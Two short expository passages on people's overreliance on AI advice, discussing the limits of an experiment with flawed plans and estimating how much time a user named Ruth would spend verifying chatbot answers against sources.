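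The experiment measured overreliance only on the flawed plans, so the result is about resistance to wrong advice. A prompt that made people suspicious of every plan would also reduce overreliance, but it would slow them down on good plans. The participants also reviewed work they had not asked for, in a session of about an hour. Someone who sees the same question every day may learn to click through it.

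All these checks take time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, while those who had links but did not open them spent 1.1 minutes. At an extra minute per question, Ruth would spend about 20 minutes for each mistake she could catch if her chatbot got one answer in 20 wrong, and 100 minutes if it got one in 100 wrong. This assumes that every check succeeds, which did not happen in that experiment. The extra time would be worth it for a drug dose, but probably not for a quiz. Checking only the answers the model marks as doubtful would take far less time, but she would then miss mistakes in the answers it states confidently.
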